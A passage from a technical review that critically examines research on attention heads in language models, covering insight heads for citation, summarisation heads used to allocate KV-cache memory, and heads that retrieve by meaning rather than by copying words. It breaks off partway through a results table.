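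The small count doesn't entirely rule out chance. If each head attended to a supporting passage by chance in just one of every 800 examples, about 50 heads would do so at least once in 40 examples. But chance would give different heads each time, and the heads in Llama 3 are largely the same across training datasets. After training on the most successful artificial dataset, 65 heads had positive insight scores, including 43 of the 48. A random set of 65 would include about three. Even with the random-string version, 26 of the 30 heads were among the 48.

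The set of 48 insight heads is real, but many of them are weak. The published group averages imply that their scores add up to about 3, an average of 0.06, so fewer than 30 of them could pass the cut-off of 0.1 that Wu and colleagues used for retrieval heads. The same calculation also gives low averages for Llama 3's MDQA heads (about 0.04) and MuSiQue heads (about 0.08). However, a high insight score should be easier to get.

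The stability may also arise because some heads put little weight on the first token and attend to many parts of the text whatever the task. Such heads would repeatedly attend to the supporting passages without selecting them. One could test this by counting how often each head's strongest attention falls on equally long passages in the eight documents that do not support the statement. Zhao and colleagues report no such control.

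After training on two of the artificial datasets, 496 and 497 of Mistral's heads had positive insight scores, almost half of the total. The label "insight head" means very little when so many heads qualify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mistral's limited attention window may be responsible for the high counts. But if the citation texts were only about 9,000 tokens long, a 16,000-token window would not have restricted any head.

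### Does citation depend on these heads?

Zhao and colleagues disabled the heads with the highest insight scores and tested each model on the citation task. For comparison, they disabled the same number of random heads and averaged the results over three draws. In both models, disabling the insight heads reduced performance more, which is the best evidence that they contribute to citing and don't merely attend to relevant text.

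This result does not show that insight heads contribute only to citing. It also does not show that citing depends more on insight heads than on retrieval heads, because the experiment used random heads as the control, which Li and Subramani's results suggest is too weak a comparison.

A second line of evidence links insight heads to how well training on artificial data transfers to the real task. For each artificial dataset, Zhao and colleagues computed recall, the share of the real task's insight heads that also had positive scores after training on that dataset. They compared recall with the model's F1 on real citations.

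| Training data | Llama 3: F1 | Heads | Recall | Mistral: F1 | Heads | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real task | 0.81 | 48 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 91 | 1.00 |
| Simplified insights, related distractors | 0.79 | 65 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 497 | 0.86 |
| Rephrased insights, related distractors | 0.70 | 53 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 259 | 0.87 |
| Simplified insights, repeated filler | 0.65 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 150 | 0.75 |
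| Rephrased insights, repeated filler | 0.61 | 31 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 496 | 0.79 |
| Random strings | 0.54 | 30 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 16 | 0.14 |

Spearman's correlation measures the relationship by comparing rankings, and equals 1 if both orders are identical. For insight heads, it is 1.0 in Llama 3 and 0.82 in Mistral, but only 0.58 in Llama 3 with all modules tuned.

The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Five datasets can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance about once in 120 tries, and this was the best result from six combinations of task and model. The other correlations included 0.22 and 0.16 for MDQA. In Llama 3, the number of insight heads also ranks the five artificial datasets as perfectly as recall does, so it is unclear whether sharing the right heads matters or just having more of them.

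The two lower correlations, published as 0.82 and 0.58, also depend on a questionable choice. They match the reported figures only if the model trained on the real task counts as a sixth data point, and that model has a recall of 1 by definition. With the five artificial datasets alone, the correlations are about 0.67 and 0.56. Even a reliable correlation would not separate insight heads from retrieval heads, because Zhao and colleagues report no equivalent figures for the heads that copy document numbers. Training data that resemble the real task might engage the right heads of both kinds.

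Patching could have provided more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues took the outputs of chosen heads from the model trained on real data and put them into a model trained on artificial data. This sometimes worked very well on MDQA. For the Llama 3 model trained on random strings, patching heads that had positive scores after both kinds of training raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.73, while patching random heads raised it only to 0.50.

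The evidence is much less clear on the citation task, where none of the gains is marked as statistically significant in either model. In Llama 3, patching the shared insight heads after training on random strings raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.60, while patching random heads lowered it to 0.48. With rephrased insights and related distractors, however, patching the shared heads raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.75, while patching random heads raised it to 0.79. For the best artificial dataset, patching the shared heads lowered F1 from 0.79 to 0.74. In Mistral, patching the shared heads changed F1 by no more than 0.05 in either direction.

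This experiment is also a poor match for the insight score, because it mostly patched activity that the score doesn't measure. Zhao and colleagues patched the heads only while the model processed the input, but the score counts only what the heads do while the model generates the answer.

The size of one comparison group also doesn't match its definition. The group is meant to contain heads with positive scores after real training but not after artificial training. For the best artificial dataset, only five heads in Llama 3 meet this definition, but the paper reports 27. The reported sizes for all five datasets fit if the group also included heads with positive scores only after artificial training, which would add 22 for the best dataset. If so, most heads in the group had no positive insight score in the model that supplied the patch, so it isn't surprising that patching them didn't help.

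### What the low similarity can show

The 0.08 comes from one task and compares attention to document labels with attention to supporting passages in the same text. Part of the contrast follows from the scoring, because a head's strongest attention can fall on only one token at a time. If it falls on the label "24" while the model produces "24", it cannot also fall on the passage, so each retrieval hit rules out an insight hit at that step.

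In question answering, a head can attend to the evidence and copy the answer at the same time, because the answer is part of the evidence. The name Rocinante, for example, appears in the paragraph that answers the question about Don Quixote's horse. The same head might also attend to the most relevant words in the citation task, and count as an insight head there only because the answer is a number printed elsewhere. The table of similarities hints slightly at this, since Llama 3's insight scores are more similar to the MuSiQue copying scores (0.28) than to the number-copying scores from the citation task (0.08).

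It matters less that one score is a fraction and the other is all or nothing. For example, if one of four heads copies the whole answer in every test and the other three copy a fifth of it, their retrieval scores are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. If copying any token were enough to score 1, all four would score 1. The cosine similarity between these two lists is 0.76, although they describe the same behaviour. A change of form can therefore lower the similarity noticeably, but is unlikely to lower it to 0.08. The fairer comparison would use Wu and colleagues' activation frequency, which counts a test if the head copies at least one token.

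The supporting passages are also far longer than the answer, so a head has many more places to score a hit. And the insight score counts a hit at any step, even when the model is producing the closing bracket after the last number. By then the model has already chosen both documents, so attention to the evidence can't affect the choice.

Zhao and colleagues describe the middle-layer position of the insight heads as "indicative of their intermediate role". They infer "task-specific subsets of retrieval heads" from the similarities, but leave open whether the subsets reflect different kinds of reasoning or different kinds of tokens. In their account, insight heads are a kind of retrieval head, and they do not claim to have found heads for synthesis.

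### Finding the passage and fetching its number

The phrase "intermediate role" suggests a simple account of the citation task. Just before the model names a document, heads in the middle layers would match the statement about central banks to the passage in document 24 and add information identifying that document to the running representation. Heads in later layers would use this information to find the label and copy "24". The two groups would have very different scores because they attend to different tokens, even though the model needs both to look up one number.

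*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a division of this kind in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. The images were strips of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers patched selected heads between runs with different images and questions. They chose the pairs so that the new answer would show whether the heads had carried the letter itself, the requested shape or the position of a panel.

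Sixteen "binding heads" in layers 15 to 21 carried the position. Copying their outputs made the model give the letter from the corresponding panel of its own image in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. "Relay heads", mostly in layers 19 to 23, then moved this position to the token where the model answers, and "gaze heads" read the letter from the panel. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the relay heads from reading the prompt text, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they did the same to random heads.

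Here, three sets of heads with different attention patterns carry out a single lookup that involves no synthesis. However, the lookup uses a short strip of pictures rather than a set of long documents, and nobody has traced the citation task in this way. The binding heads also do their matching while the model processes the question, a stage that the insight score does not cover.

Work on text models partly fits this account. Gupta, You and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models*, trained a later version of Mistral-7B to read a query and a list of documents and output the number of the most relevant one. In the example they plot, attention from the end of the prompt to the relevant document was weak in the early layers and strongest in roughly layers 8 to 24. They also gave a version of the model extra training on the attention in one middle layer, and could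 rank the documents from that attention before the model generated a number. The middle layers thus contain enough information to select a document. But Gupta and colleagues averaged over all heads in a layer and did not examine how the model turns the selection into a number.

The lookup may not need two groups of heads. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism in which one token's vector holds both an address and a "payload", the information to be retrieved. A later token holds a copy of the address. The QK circuit matches the two copies, and the OV circuit brings the payload forward to the later token. In the citation task, each document's label comes before its text, so the vectors of the passage's tokens could already contain the document's number. A head could then copy the number from the passage without attending to the label. It would have a high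 insight score and a retrieval score of zero, even though it does the same thing as a retrieval head. Measuring what the insight heads write, for example whether they raise the logit of "24", would test this.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to study citing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked simple factual questions with a single document that was either relevant or not, and measured whether the model opened a citation bracket or ended the sentence. They found no single "citation head". Early components detected that the document and the question mentioned the same entity, a dense band of heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 contributed next, and later components settled the decision. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, yet no single head could restore much of it.

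The middle band matches the position of the insight heads, but the experiment tested only whether the model cites, not which document it chooses, because there was only one document. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the same components on questions with several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right set rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. This is a large relative gain, but almost all answers still had wrong or incomplete citations.

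*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* gives the clearest reason not to infer separate functions from separate heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the 32 heads with the most attention from the question to the relevant passages were among the top 32 copying heads. Despite this small overlap, the first group was important for plain retrieval. Disabling those 32 heads almost completely destroyed performance on the needle test, while disabling the top 32 copying heads did much less harm. The overlap also depends on the cut-off, since half of the top 64 heads in each ranking were the same.

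### Tests that are missing

Zhao and colleagues masked insight heads only on the citation task. The next step would be to mask them on MDQA, where the model also has to find a relevant paragraph but can copy the answer from it. If insight heads find passages in general, the model should lose accuracy there too. If accuracy did not fall, and masking the MDQA retrieval heads did not impair citation, that would be a double dissociation and a good argument that the two kinds of head have separate functions.

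They also did not test the model's citations with the heads that copy document numbers masked. The two-step account predicts that this would make the citations much less accurate, since a model that has found the right passage still has to produce its number. The types of error might also help distinguish the two kinds of head. The model should cite the wrong documents without the insight heads, but without the copying heads it might cite numbers that belong to no document.

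Computing the insight score on MDQA and MuSiQue, with the supporting passages as the target, would show whether the same middle-layer heads appear there. This test would take less compute because it needs no masking. On MuSiQue, it would also count attention to the passages that lead to the final one.

These tests would reveal little about summarising, because the model in the citation experiments never writes a summary. The original task of Laban and colleagues would allow a better test, since it scores a summary's content (coverage) separately from its citations. If disabling the insight heads lowered the citation score but left coverage unchanged, their role would be to trace statements back to documents. If coverage fell as well, the heads would also matter for collecting the content. But a summary can get full coverage by taking each insight from a single document, so a test of synthesis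 would need statements that no single document supports.

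## What are summarisation heads, and how are they found?

The name "summarisation head" comes from a method for saving memory. In *SGD-KV*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) had models list keywords for a series of short documents, and looked for heads that attend from each keyword back to the same word in the source. This measures something much closer to copying than to summarising, and the method's clearest gains came on a retrieval test. The researchers nevertheless believe these heads specialise in "hierarchical information aggregation", which would make them good candidates for heads that perform synthesis.

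### Earlier studies of models that summarise

Cao and Wang (2021), in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, tried to improve summaries by controlling which words individual heads could attend to. They used BART, which has an encoder that processes the article and a decoder that writes the summary. Some of the decoder's heads attend to the encoded article. For chosen heads, they masked every word of the article except the important ones.

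To see which heads this helped, they identified the important words by matching the article against a reference summary, then applied the mask to one head at a time. They measured the result with ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with the reference. The gains were largest in the top layers, and applying the mask to 15 of the 16 heads in the top layer together gave the best result. The gain from applying the mask to a whole layer differed from the sum of the gains for its heads, so the heads don't seem to select content independently. If they select it jointly, scoring each head separately can miss part of the effect.

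Cao and Wang also recorded which word each head attended to most. In the top layers it was often the word the model was about to write, while in the bottom layers it was more often an important word that the model did not write at that step. Insight heads similarly attend to evidence while the model writes something else. When a separate program chose the important words, the method raised ROUGE-1, the score for single words, from 44.19 to 45.54 on CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles whose summaries reuse much of the original wording. It made almost no difference on XSum, where summaries reuse less.

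Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, compared a small GPT-2 model before and after training on CNN/DailyMail. One of the measures was attention entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens:

$$H=-\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

A head that divides its attention equally among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39. If it puts 97% on one token and 1% on each of the others, the entropy is 0.17. After training, entropy was lower in 62% of heads, or about 89 of the model's 144.

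Mishra interprets the drop in entropy as a shift towards selecting important content, but entropy depends only on how concentrated the attention is. It would also fall if a head put more weight on the first token of the text, where attention seems to contribute little, and it could stay the same if a head switched from an unimportant word to the key fact. Mishra did not train the model on any other task for comparison, so the drop may be a general effect of fine-tuning on news articles.

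Mishra places a "summarization circuit" in layers 2, 3 and 5, where attention changed most on average. Elsewhere Mishra names layers 5 to 8, and the two heads that changed most are apparently in layers 6 and 10. To test the idea, Mishra applied LoRA to layers 2, 3 and 5 only, and got a ROUGE-1 of 0.182, compared with 0.148 for standard LoRA. But the targeted version also used a different learning rate and batch size. The standard version may have trained badly, since its score for two-word sequences (0.050) was below that of the untrained model (0.057). A fairer test would have compared these layers with three others, using the same settings. Mishra acknowledges doing no causal tracing.

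### Counting chunks and listing keywords

Liu and colleagues join short documents, such as news articles and chat dialogues, from summarisation datasets into one long text, and record where each document begins and ends. The model must state how many distinct chunks the text contains and list a few keywords for each.

This takes some understanding, because the model has to detect where the subject changes and pick out the words that matter in each document. The model never writes a summary, and it doesn't have to combine passages, because the documents are unrelated and each list of keywords concerns only one of them.

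After discarding invalid responses, Liu and colleagues score each head by how strongly it attends from the keywords to the source:

$$I_h=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{m=1}^{c}\frac{1}{|K_m|}\sum_{j\in K_m}\max_n A_h\big(p^{o}_{j},\,p^{i}_{j,n}\big)$$

Here $c$ is the number of chunks and $K_m$ is the set of keywords for chunk $m$. $A_h(p^{o}_{j},p^{i}_{j,n})$ is the head's attention weight from keyword $j$ in the output to the $n$th place where the same word occurs in the source. If a keyword occurs several times in the source, only the highest weight counts. The formula averages these weights over the keywords of each chunk, then over the chunks. A head's final summarisation score is its average over all valid responses.

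Suppose that the text consists of a report on a harbour strike and a chat about a birthday party, and that each keyword is one token.

| Chunk | Keyword | Attention to each occurrence | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | strike | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Report | harbour | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chat | party | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chat | cake | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chat | candles | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average is 0.40 for the report and 0.30 for the chat, so the head scores 0.35.

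The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues also requires the word in the source to match the word in the output. It differs mainly in counting a word only if the head's strongest attention falls on it, whereas the summarisation score counts the attention weight itself. If the head in the example put 0.60 of its attention on the first token of the text and 0.30 on "harbour", it would score zero for that word under their rule. The summarisation score is less strict, but it still measures attention to a repeated word.

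It would even penalise some kinds of aggregation. If a head gathered the subject of the report by spreading its attention evenly over 50 relevant words, it would have a weight of only 0.02 on "strike" and a very low score. And if the model chose the keyword "dispute", which does not occur in the report, no head could get credit for it, even one that attended closely to the relevant sentences.

The formula is also ambiguous about timing. Taken literally, it measures attention from the keyword's own position, which the model processes only after it has chosen that word. Attention at that point could help to complete a keyword of several tokens, but not to choose the first one. Liu and colleagues may have meant the step before, when the model produces the keyword, as in the retrieval score.

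### How the scores determine the use of memory

Liu and colleagues wanted to shrink the KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, without losing the information that a model needs. They don't set a cut-off above which a head counts as a summarisation head. Every head gets a share of the cache in proportion to its score:

$$b_h=f+e+R\,M\,\frac{s_h}{\bar{s}}$$

Here $b_h$ is the number of tokens that head $h$ keeps. Every head keeps the first $f$ and last $e$ tokens of the text, and the last term sets how many of the $M$ tokens in between it keeps. $R$ is the share of the cache to keep, $s_h$ is the head's score, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score across the model.

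In one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, every seven heads share one set of keys and values. Each of the 28 layers has four sets, for a total of 112. Each set takes the highest score among its seven heads, and that score determines how many of the middle tokens the set keeps. Suppose there are 100,000 tokens in the middle and $R$ is 25%. A set with an average score keeps 25,000 of them, and a set with twice the average keeps 50,000. A set with more than four times the average keeps all 100,000, and the rest of its allocation goes to other high-scoring sets. Within each set, the method keeps the tokens that received the most attention from the last 128 tokens of the prompt, which include the question.

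The idea of sharing the cache in proportion to a score comes from an earlier method, HeadKV. In *Not All Heads Matter*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) designed HeadKV around what they call retrieval-reasoning heads, or R2 heads. They objected that the retrieval score is zero for nearly 70% of heads, which makes it a poor basis for dividing memory, and that it does not account for reasoning. Their needle contains a reasoning step and two possible answers. For example, the model may have to work out from John's and Mary's ages who is younger, then name that person's favourite thing.

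For an answer of $N$ tokens, the R2 score takes the $N$ tokens that a head attends to most at each step. It adds up the attention weights of those in the correct answer and averages the totals over the steps. Attention to the ages does not count towards the score. R2 heads therefore attend to the right answer when finding it requires reasoning, but they don't necessarily do any of the reasoning.

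DuoAttention, the other main comparison, divides heads into two groups. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, define a retrieval head as one that changes the model's output significantly when it can read only the first and the most recent tokens. They give each set of keys and values a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the two versions of the head's output:

$$\alpha\cdot\text{full attention}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{restricted attention}$$

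They then train only the gates. The model has to recall ten random 32-word passkeys hidden in a long text, and the training keeps its internal activity close to that of the original model while a penalty pushes the gates towards zero. Heads whose gates stay high keep a full cache, and the rest keep only the first and most recent tokens. This measures whether a head needs distant text more directly than any attention score does, though the training covers only passkey recall.

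For the results they label "DuoAttention", Liu and colleagues ranked the heads by R2 score, gave the top quarter a full cache and restricted the others. Their comparison covers two scores and two ways of dividing memory, but it does not test Xiao and colleagues' method of finding heads because it does not use trained gates.

### Results on retrieval

The clearest gains are on MRCR, a test of long conversations that OpenAI released. Mai and Attia (2025) explain in *HELM Long Context* that a user in the conversation makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs. The model then has to reproduce, for example, the second poem, with a random string of characters in front. A program compares the response with the original text and gives zero if the string is missing. Mai and Attia class MRCR as a retrieval test. The model has to tell similar passages apart and copy one exactly,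 which is almost the opposite of summarising.

Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B did poorly on MRCR, so they fine-tuned it on a mixture that included 10,000 synthetic MRCR examples. They kept the head scores they had computed before this training. The table shows accuracy with a quarter of the cache. "All or nothing" means that 25% of heads keep a full cache and the others keep only the first and most recent tokens.

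| Head scores | Division of memory | 64k | 128k | 256k | 512k | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full cache for all heads | 95.01 | 96.38 | 88.60 | 63.84 | 43.29 |
| Summarisation | Proportional (SGD-KV) | 85.09 | 87.19 | 83.29 | 48.86 | 34.16 |
| R2 | Proportional (HeadKV) | 68.52 | 74.81 | 66.98 | 44.36 | 28.90 |
| R2 | All or nothing | 85.80 | 89.82 | 73.78 | 39.10 | 24.73 |
| Summarisation | All or nothing | 70.56 | 79.55 | 65.24 | 28.45 | not reported |

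SGD-KV beats HeadKV at every length, scoring 34.16 against 28.90 at one million tokens. Its score at that length is still about a fifth below the full cache's 43.29, although Liu and colleagues say the method saves memory without losing accuracy.

When heads get all or nothing, R2 scores instead do better than summarisation scores at every length in the table, by about 9 to 15 points. If summarisation scores were better at identifying the heads that matter for MRCR, they should help under both ways of dividing memory. Liu and colleagues suggest using R2 scores to rank heads by retrieval ability and summarisation scores to decide how much cache each head should get.

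The spread of the scores could explain this pattern. Under SGD-KV, four of the 112 sets scored high enough to keep everything, while under HeadKV none did. The way memory is spread strongly affects accuracy. When Liu and colleagues set all below-average summarisation scores to zero, 19 sets kept everything, and accuracy rose from 91.30 to 95.51 at 8,000 tokens but fell from 83.29 to 70.03 at 256,000. A fair comparison of the two rankings would give heads of the same rank the same amount of cache.

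High-scoring heads matter for the task. When Liu and colleagues reversed the shares, so that a head meant to get 10% of its cache got 90%, accuracy at 128,000 tokens fell from 87.19 to 8.21, even with three times the total memory. But accuracy would probably also fall if the high scorers were mostly retrieval heads.

HeadKV and SGD-KV perform about equally well on Qwen3-32B, which had no special training. HeadKV scores higher at 8,000 tokens (78.16 to 77.05) and 32,000 tokens (65.72 to 62.02), while SGD-KV scores higher at 16,000 (68.22 to 65.90) and 64,000 (40.13 to 34.90).

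Another experiment favours the summarisation scores more. The question at the end of the prompt normally helps to select which tokens to keep, but in practice a system may have to compress a text before anyone asks about it. Liu and colleagues replaced the question with a fixed instruction to divide the text into chunks and choose keywords. At 128,000 tokens, SGD-KV fell only from 87.19 to 83.96, while HeadKV fell from 74.81 to 57.13. Scores from a keyword task may therefore be a good guide to what to keep when the question is unknown, which is useful for saving memory. However, the model's task in this experiment is still to copy a passage.

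### Results on tasks that use more of the text

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *ETHIC*, designed tests that require a model to use nearly the whole text. They divided texts into chunks of up to 512 tokens and had GPT-4o judge which chunks each task required. On average, their tasks required 91% of the chunks, compared with 10% to 56% for six other benchmarks. ETHIC has four kinds of task. The model lists all items of a certain type, such as the characters in a book (recalling), puts shuffled summaries of a text's sections into the right order (organising), identifies which medical abstracts belong to a given review or which legal passages cite a given case (attributing), or writes a summary of every section (summarising).

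Liu and colleagues report results for the first three tasks but not for summarising, the only one that would have directly tested whether the name "summarisation heads" fits. On Qwen3-32B, SGD-KV averages 28.38, HeadKV 28.19 and the full cache 28.53. Nearly all of SGD-KV's small lead over HeadKV comes from recalling (28.60 against 28.05), which mostly involves finding and copying names. On organising, which depends more on the structure of the whole text, HeadKV is slightly ahead, with 25.61 against 25.60 on Qwen3-32B and 15.48 against 15.38 on Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and colleagues attribute the small differences to the difficulty of the tasks, since even a full cache gives low scores.

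*BABILong* (2024) comes closest to testing synthesis. It scatters the facts needed for simple reasoning problems through long natural texts. In one problem, people pick up objects, move between rooms and put the objects down, and the model has to work out where the milk was before it reached the office. HeadKV is level with SGD-KV or slightly ahead at every length, and both score 94.2 at one million tokens. These scores provide little evidence about which heads combine facts, because Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on 25,000 BABILong examples and both methods came within about one point of the full cache at every length, leaving hardly any room for a difference.

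### How much they overlap with retrieval heads

To check whether the scores are stable, Liu and colleagues ranked all heads by score on different sets of texts and compared the top heads in each ranking. They divided the number of heads that appear in both top lists by the number that appear in either. For example, if two lists of 100 heads share 95, the result is 95/105, or 0.90. Two samples of 100 texts from the same dataset gave values above 0.9. Agreement between different datasets was also high, especially between two sets of dialogues. The score therefore measures a stable property of the heads, at least for this task.

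Liu and colleagues also compared the summarisation ranking with rankings by retrieval score and R2 score. The top 20% of heads are largely the same in all three, but the rankings diverge between the top 20% and the top 60%. The researchers take this divergence as confirmation that summarisation heads do more than simple retrieval.

This is weak evidence for a new kind of head, because the overlap is greatest among the highest scorers, which one would expect to differ if summarisation heads were a separate group. The top 20% is also broad compared with the 3% to 6% of heads that passed Wu and colleagues' cut-off for retrieval heads, so it can include all the strong retrieval heads and many weaker ones.

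Ties may account for some of the divergence further down the rankings, because roughly half or more of the heads in Wu and colleagues' models had a retrieval score of zero. If Qwen2.5-7B is similar, about the lower half of its retrieval ranking is in no meaningful order, and any other ranking would disagree with it there. Fu and colleagues found that R2 scores are much less often zero, so ties are less of a problem for them, but those scores come from a different formula as well as a different task. Applying the summarisation formula to an ordinary needle test would show whether the task makes any difference.

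Liu and colleagues regard retrieval as the foundation of these heads. They note that R2 scores and summarisation scores produce similar cache distributions, and conclude that summarisation heads handle both simple retrieval and more complex aggregation. Their method gives somewhat more cache to the earlier layers, which they consider essential for complex reasoning and summarising. They did not test this, for example by removing the extra cache from those layers and examining the model's summaries.

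### Tests on written summaries

The other methods for saving memory do have results on summaries. Fu and colleagues tested HeadKV on government reports (GovReport), meeting transcripts (QMSum) and groups of news articles (MultiNews), keeping an average of only 128 tokens per head. These are the scores:

| Model | Cache | GovReport | QMSum | MultiNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Full | 28.71 | 23.26 | 26.64 |
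| | Shared by retrieval score | 21.08 | 22.35 | 22.50 |
| | Shared by R2 score | 21.76 | 22.16 | 23.94 |
| Mistral 7B | Full | 32.87 | 24.24 | 27.10 |
| | Shared by retrieval score | 22.19 | 22.86 | 22.57 |
| | Shared by R2 score | 24.30 | 23.48 | 24.18 |

R2 scores do better in five of the six comparisons, by up to 2.1 points. This suggests that the retrieval score is too low for some heads that help with summaries. It is less clear that those heads help with reasoning, because the R2 score differs from the retrieval score in both its test question and its formula. Fu and colleagues separated the two changes only for question answering. With Llama 3, the new formula alone raised the average from 30.38 to 31.04, and the harder questions raised it to 32.00. With Mistral, the formula made almost no difference, and the harder questions added 0.4.

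The heads that Xiao and colleagues found using only passkey recall also preserve summary quality well. With half the cache, their version of Llama 3 8B scored 27.72 on MultiNews and 32.72 on GovReport, compared with 27.73 and 34.23 for the full cache. However, a cruder method, which kept only the first and most recent tokens in every head, scored 24.85 and 29.08 with the same amount of memory. A model can evidently get many of a summary's words right after losing much of the text, so these scores are not very sensitive to the choice of heads.

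He, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Task-KV*, doubted that any fixed list of heads suits every task, so their method selects heads anew for each input. It computes the attention-weighted average of the values each head reads, then finds the centre of these averages in each layer. The heads farthest from the centre, which they call heterogeneous heads, keep a full cache. The others keep only the first and most recent tokens, plus a few from the middle that receive strong attention.

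He and colleagues found that different heads lay far from the centre in retrieval, summarisation and code completion. This could reflect the texts as much as the tasks, because the values a head reads depend on the input text, and a meeting transcript has little in common with a program. Running a model twice on the same document, once with a question and once with a request for a summary, would separate the two explanations.

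They also removed the heads near the centre from the top 12 layers of a Mistral model. The model could still recall a passkey but did much worse at reasoning over scattered facts, so they concluded that these heads serve reasoning. However, by the paper's settings, this would have left at most about five of the 32 heads in each of those layers. Reasoning over several facts is harder than recalling one passkey, and may be impaired more by removing that many heads, whichever they are.

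Choosing heads for each input improved summaries very little. The table shows average ROUGE-L scores on GovReport and QMSum. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the reference. SnapKV gives every head the same amount of cache.

| Model | Share of cache kept | Task-KV | HeadKV with R2 scores | SnapKV | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 21.35 | 21.34 | 21.20 | 22.71 |
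| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 22.27 | 22.13 | 22.01 | 22.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 26.01 | 25.76 | 25.92 | 27.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 27.44 | 27.25 | 26.83 | 27.33 |

Task-KV leads HeadKV by between 0.01 and 0.25 points. On a separate test of summaries that depend on distant parts of a text, it leads in three of four comparisons, also by small margins. Summarising may depend on much the same heads as retrieval, in which case selecting heads anew for each task would add little. But SnapKV, which treats all heads alike, comes within 0.61 points of Task-KV in every row, so a test with this much memory can hardly show which heads matter for a summary.

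## Which heads answer from the meaning of a passage instead of copying its words?

Retrieval scores and summarisation scores both rise when a head attends to a word that the model then repeats. A head could also attend to one word and make the model more likely to produce a different one. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) introduces a score that can detect this. In one model, disabling the 50 heads with the highest scores left it unable to answer questions that share no key words with the relevant passage. But disabling the top-scoring heads also impaired ordinary copying in five of six models, so they do not seem to be a separate system for handling meaning.

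### Questions that share no words with the needle

In an ordinary needle test, the question and the needle share a phrase such as "the best thing to do in San Francisco", so a model can find the needle by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this shortcut. For example, the needle might say that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, while the question asks which character has been to Paris. The needle doesn't contain the word "Paris", so the model has to know where the Eiffel Tower is. A harder version asks who has been to France, which takes one more step of reasoning.

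Models do much worse on this test as the text gets longer. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering task in the same study, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%.

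Gema and colleagues call this kind of task non-literal retrieval and say that the answer may share no words with the needle. In NoLiMa, however, the needle contains the answer, "Yuki", and only the question's words differ from the needle's. NoLiMa therefore tests whether a model can find a passage by its meaning, but not whether it can produce an answer that the passage never states, such as "no" when asked whether the traveller who wakes at nine can catch the 7:40 ferry.

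The copying score probably fails here, even though the name is there to be copied, because of the order of the words. When the model processes "Eiffel Tower", it has already read "Yuki", and its heads can add information about the name to the vectors of the later tokens. A head that answers the question can then read the name from the position of "Eiffel Tower". This doesn't raise the head's retrieval score, because the word it attends to differs from the word the model generates. NoLiMa also has needles in the reverse order, such as "The Eiffel Tower is next to where Yuki lives". The vectors for the landmark can't contain the name in these needles, because the model reads from left to right. Modarressi and colleagues found this order harder for models, which fits the explanation.

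In Gema and colleagues' tests, the top head on an ordinary needle test had an average retrieval score of 0.97, while the top head on NoLiMa averaged 0.03. Part of this drop may come from how the score is calculated. Wu and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the whole needle, but a NoLiMa answer is only a name, so a head that perfectly copied a one-token name from a 12-token needle would score 1/12, or about 0.08. Gema and colleagues do not say whether they kept this denominator. It would not change the ranking of the heads much, but the NoLiMa ranking was also poor, since disabling its top five heads slightly improved one model's answers.

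### Two scores that relax the copying rule

Two methods from 2025 tried to find a wider range of heads while still measuring only attention. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* calls its heads QRHeads. The researchers measure attention while the model processes the question, before it has generated anything. For a question $q$ and the set $D^*$ of tokens in the relevant passages, the score is

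$$\text{QRscore}(h)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\;\sum_{j\in D^*}a_{ij}$$

If a head gives the relevant passage 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 of its attention from a question's three tokens, its score is the average, 0.3. The formula doesn't use the model's output, so the score is the same whether the model copies the passage, paraphrases it or answers "no".

The researchers averaged the score over 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of whether a chat assistant can remember long conversations. They then used the top heads to find relevant passages for new questions, ranking passages by how much attention these heads gave them minus the attention the same passages received when the question was "N/A". The table shows the percentage of relevant passages that ranked in the top five.

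| Heads used to rank the passages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
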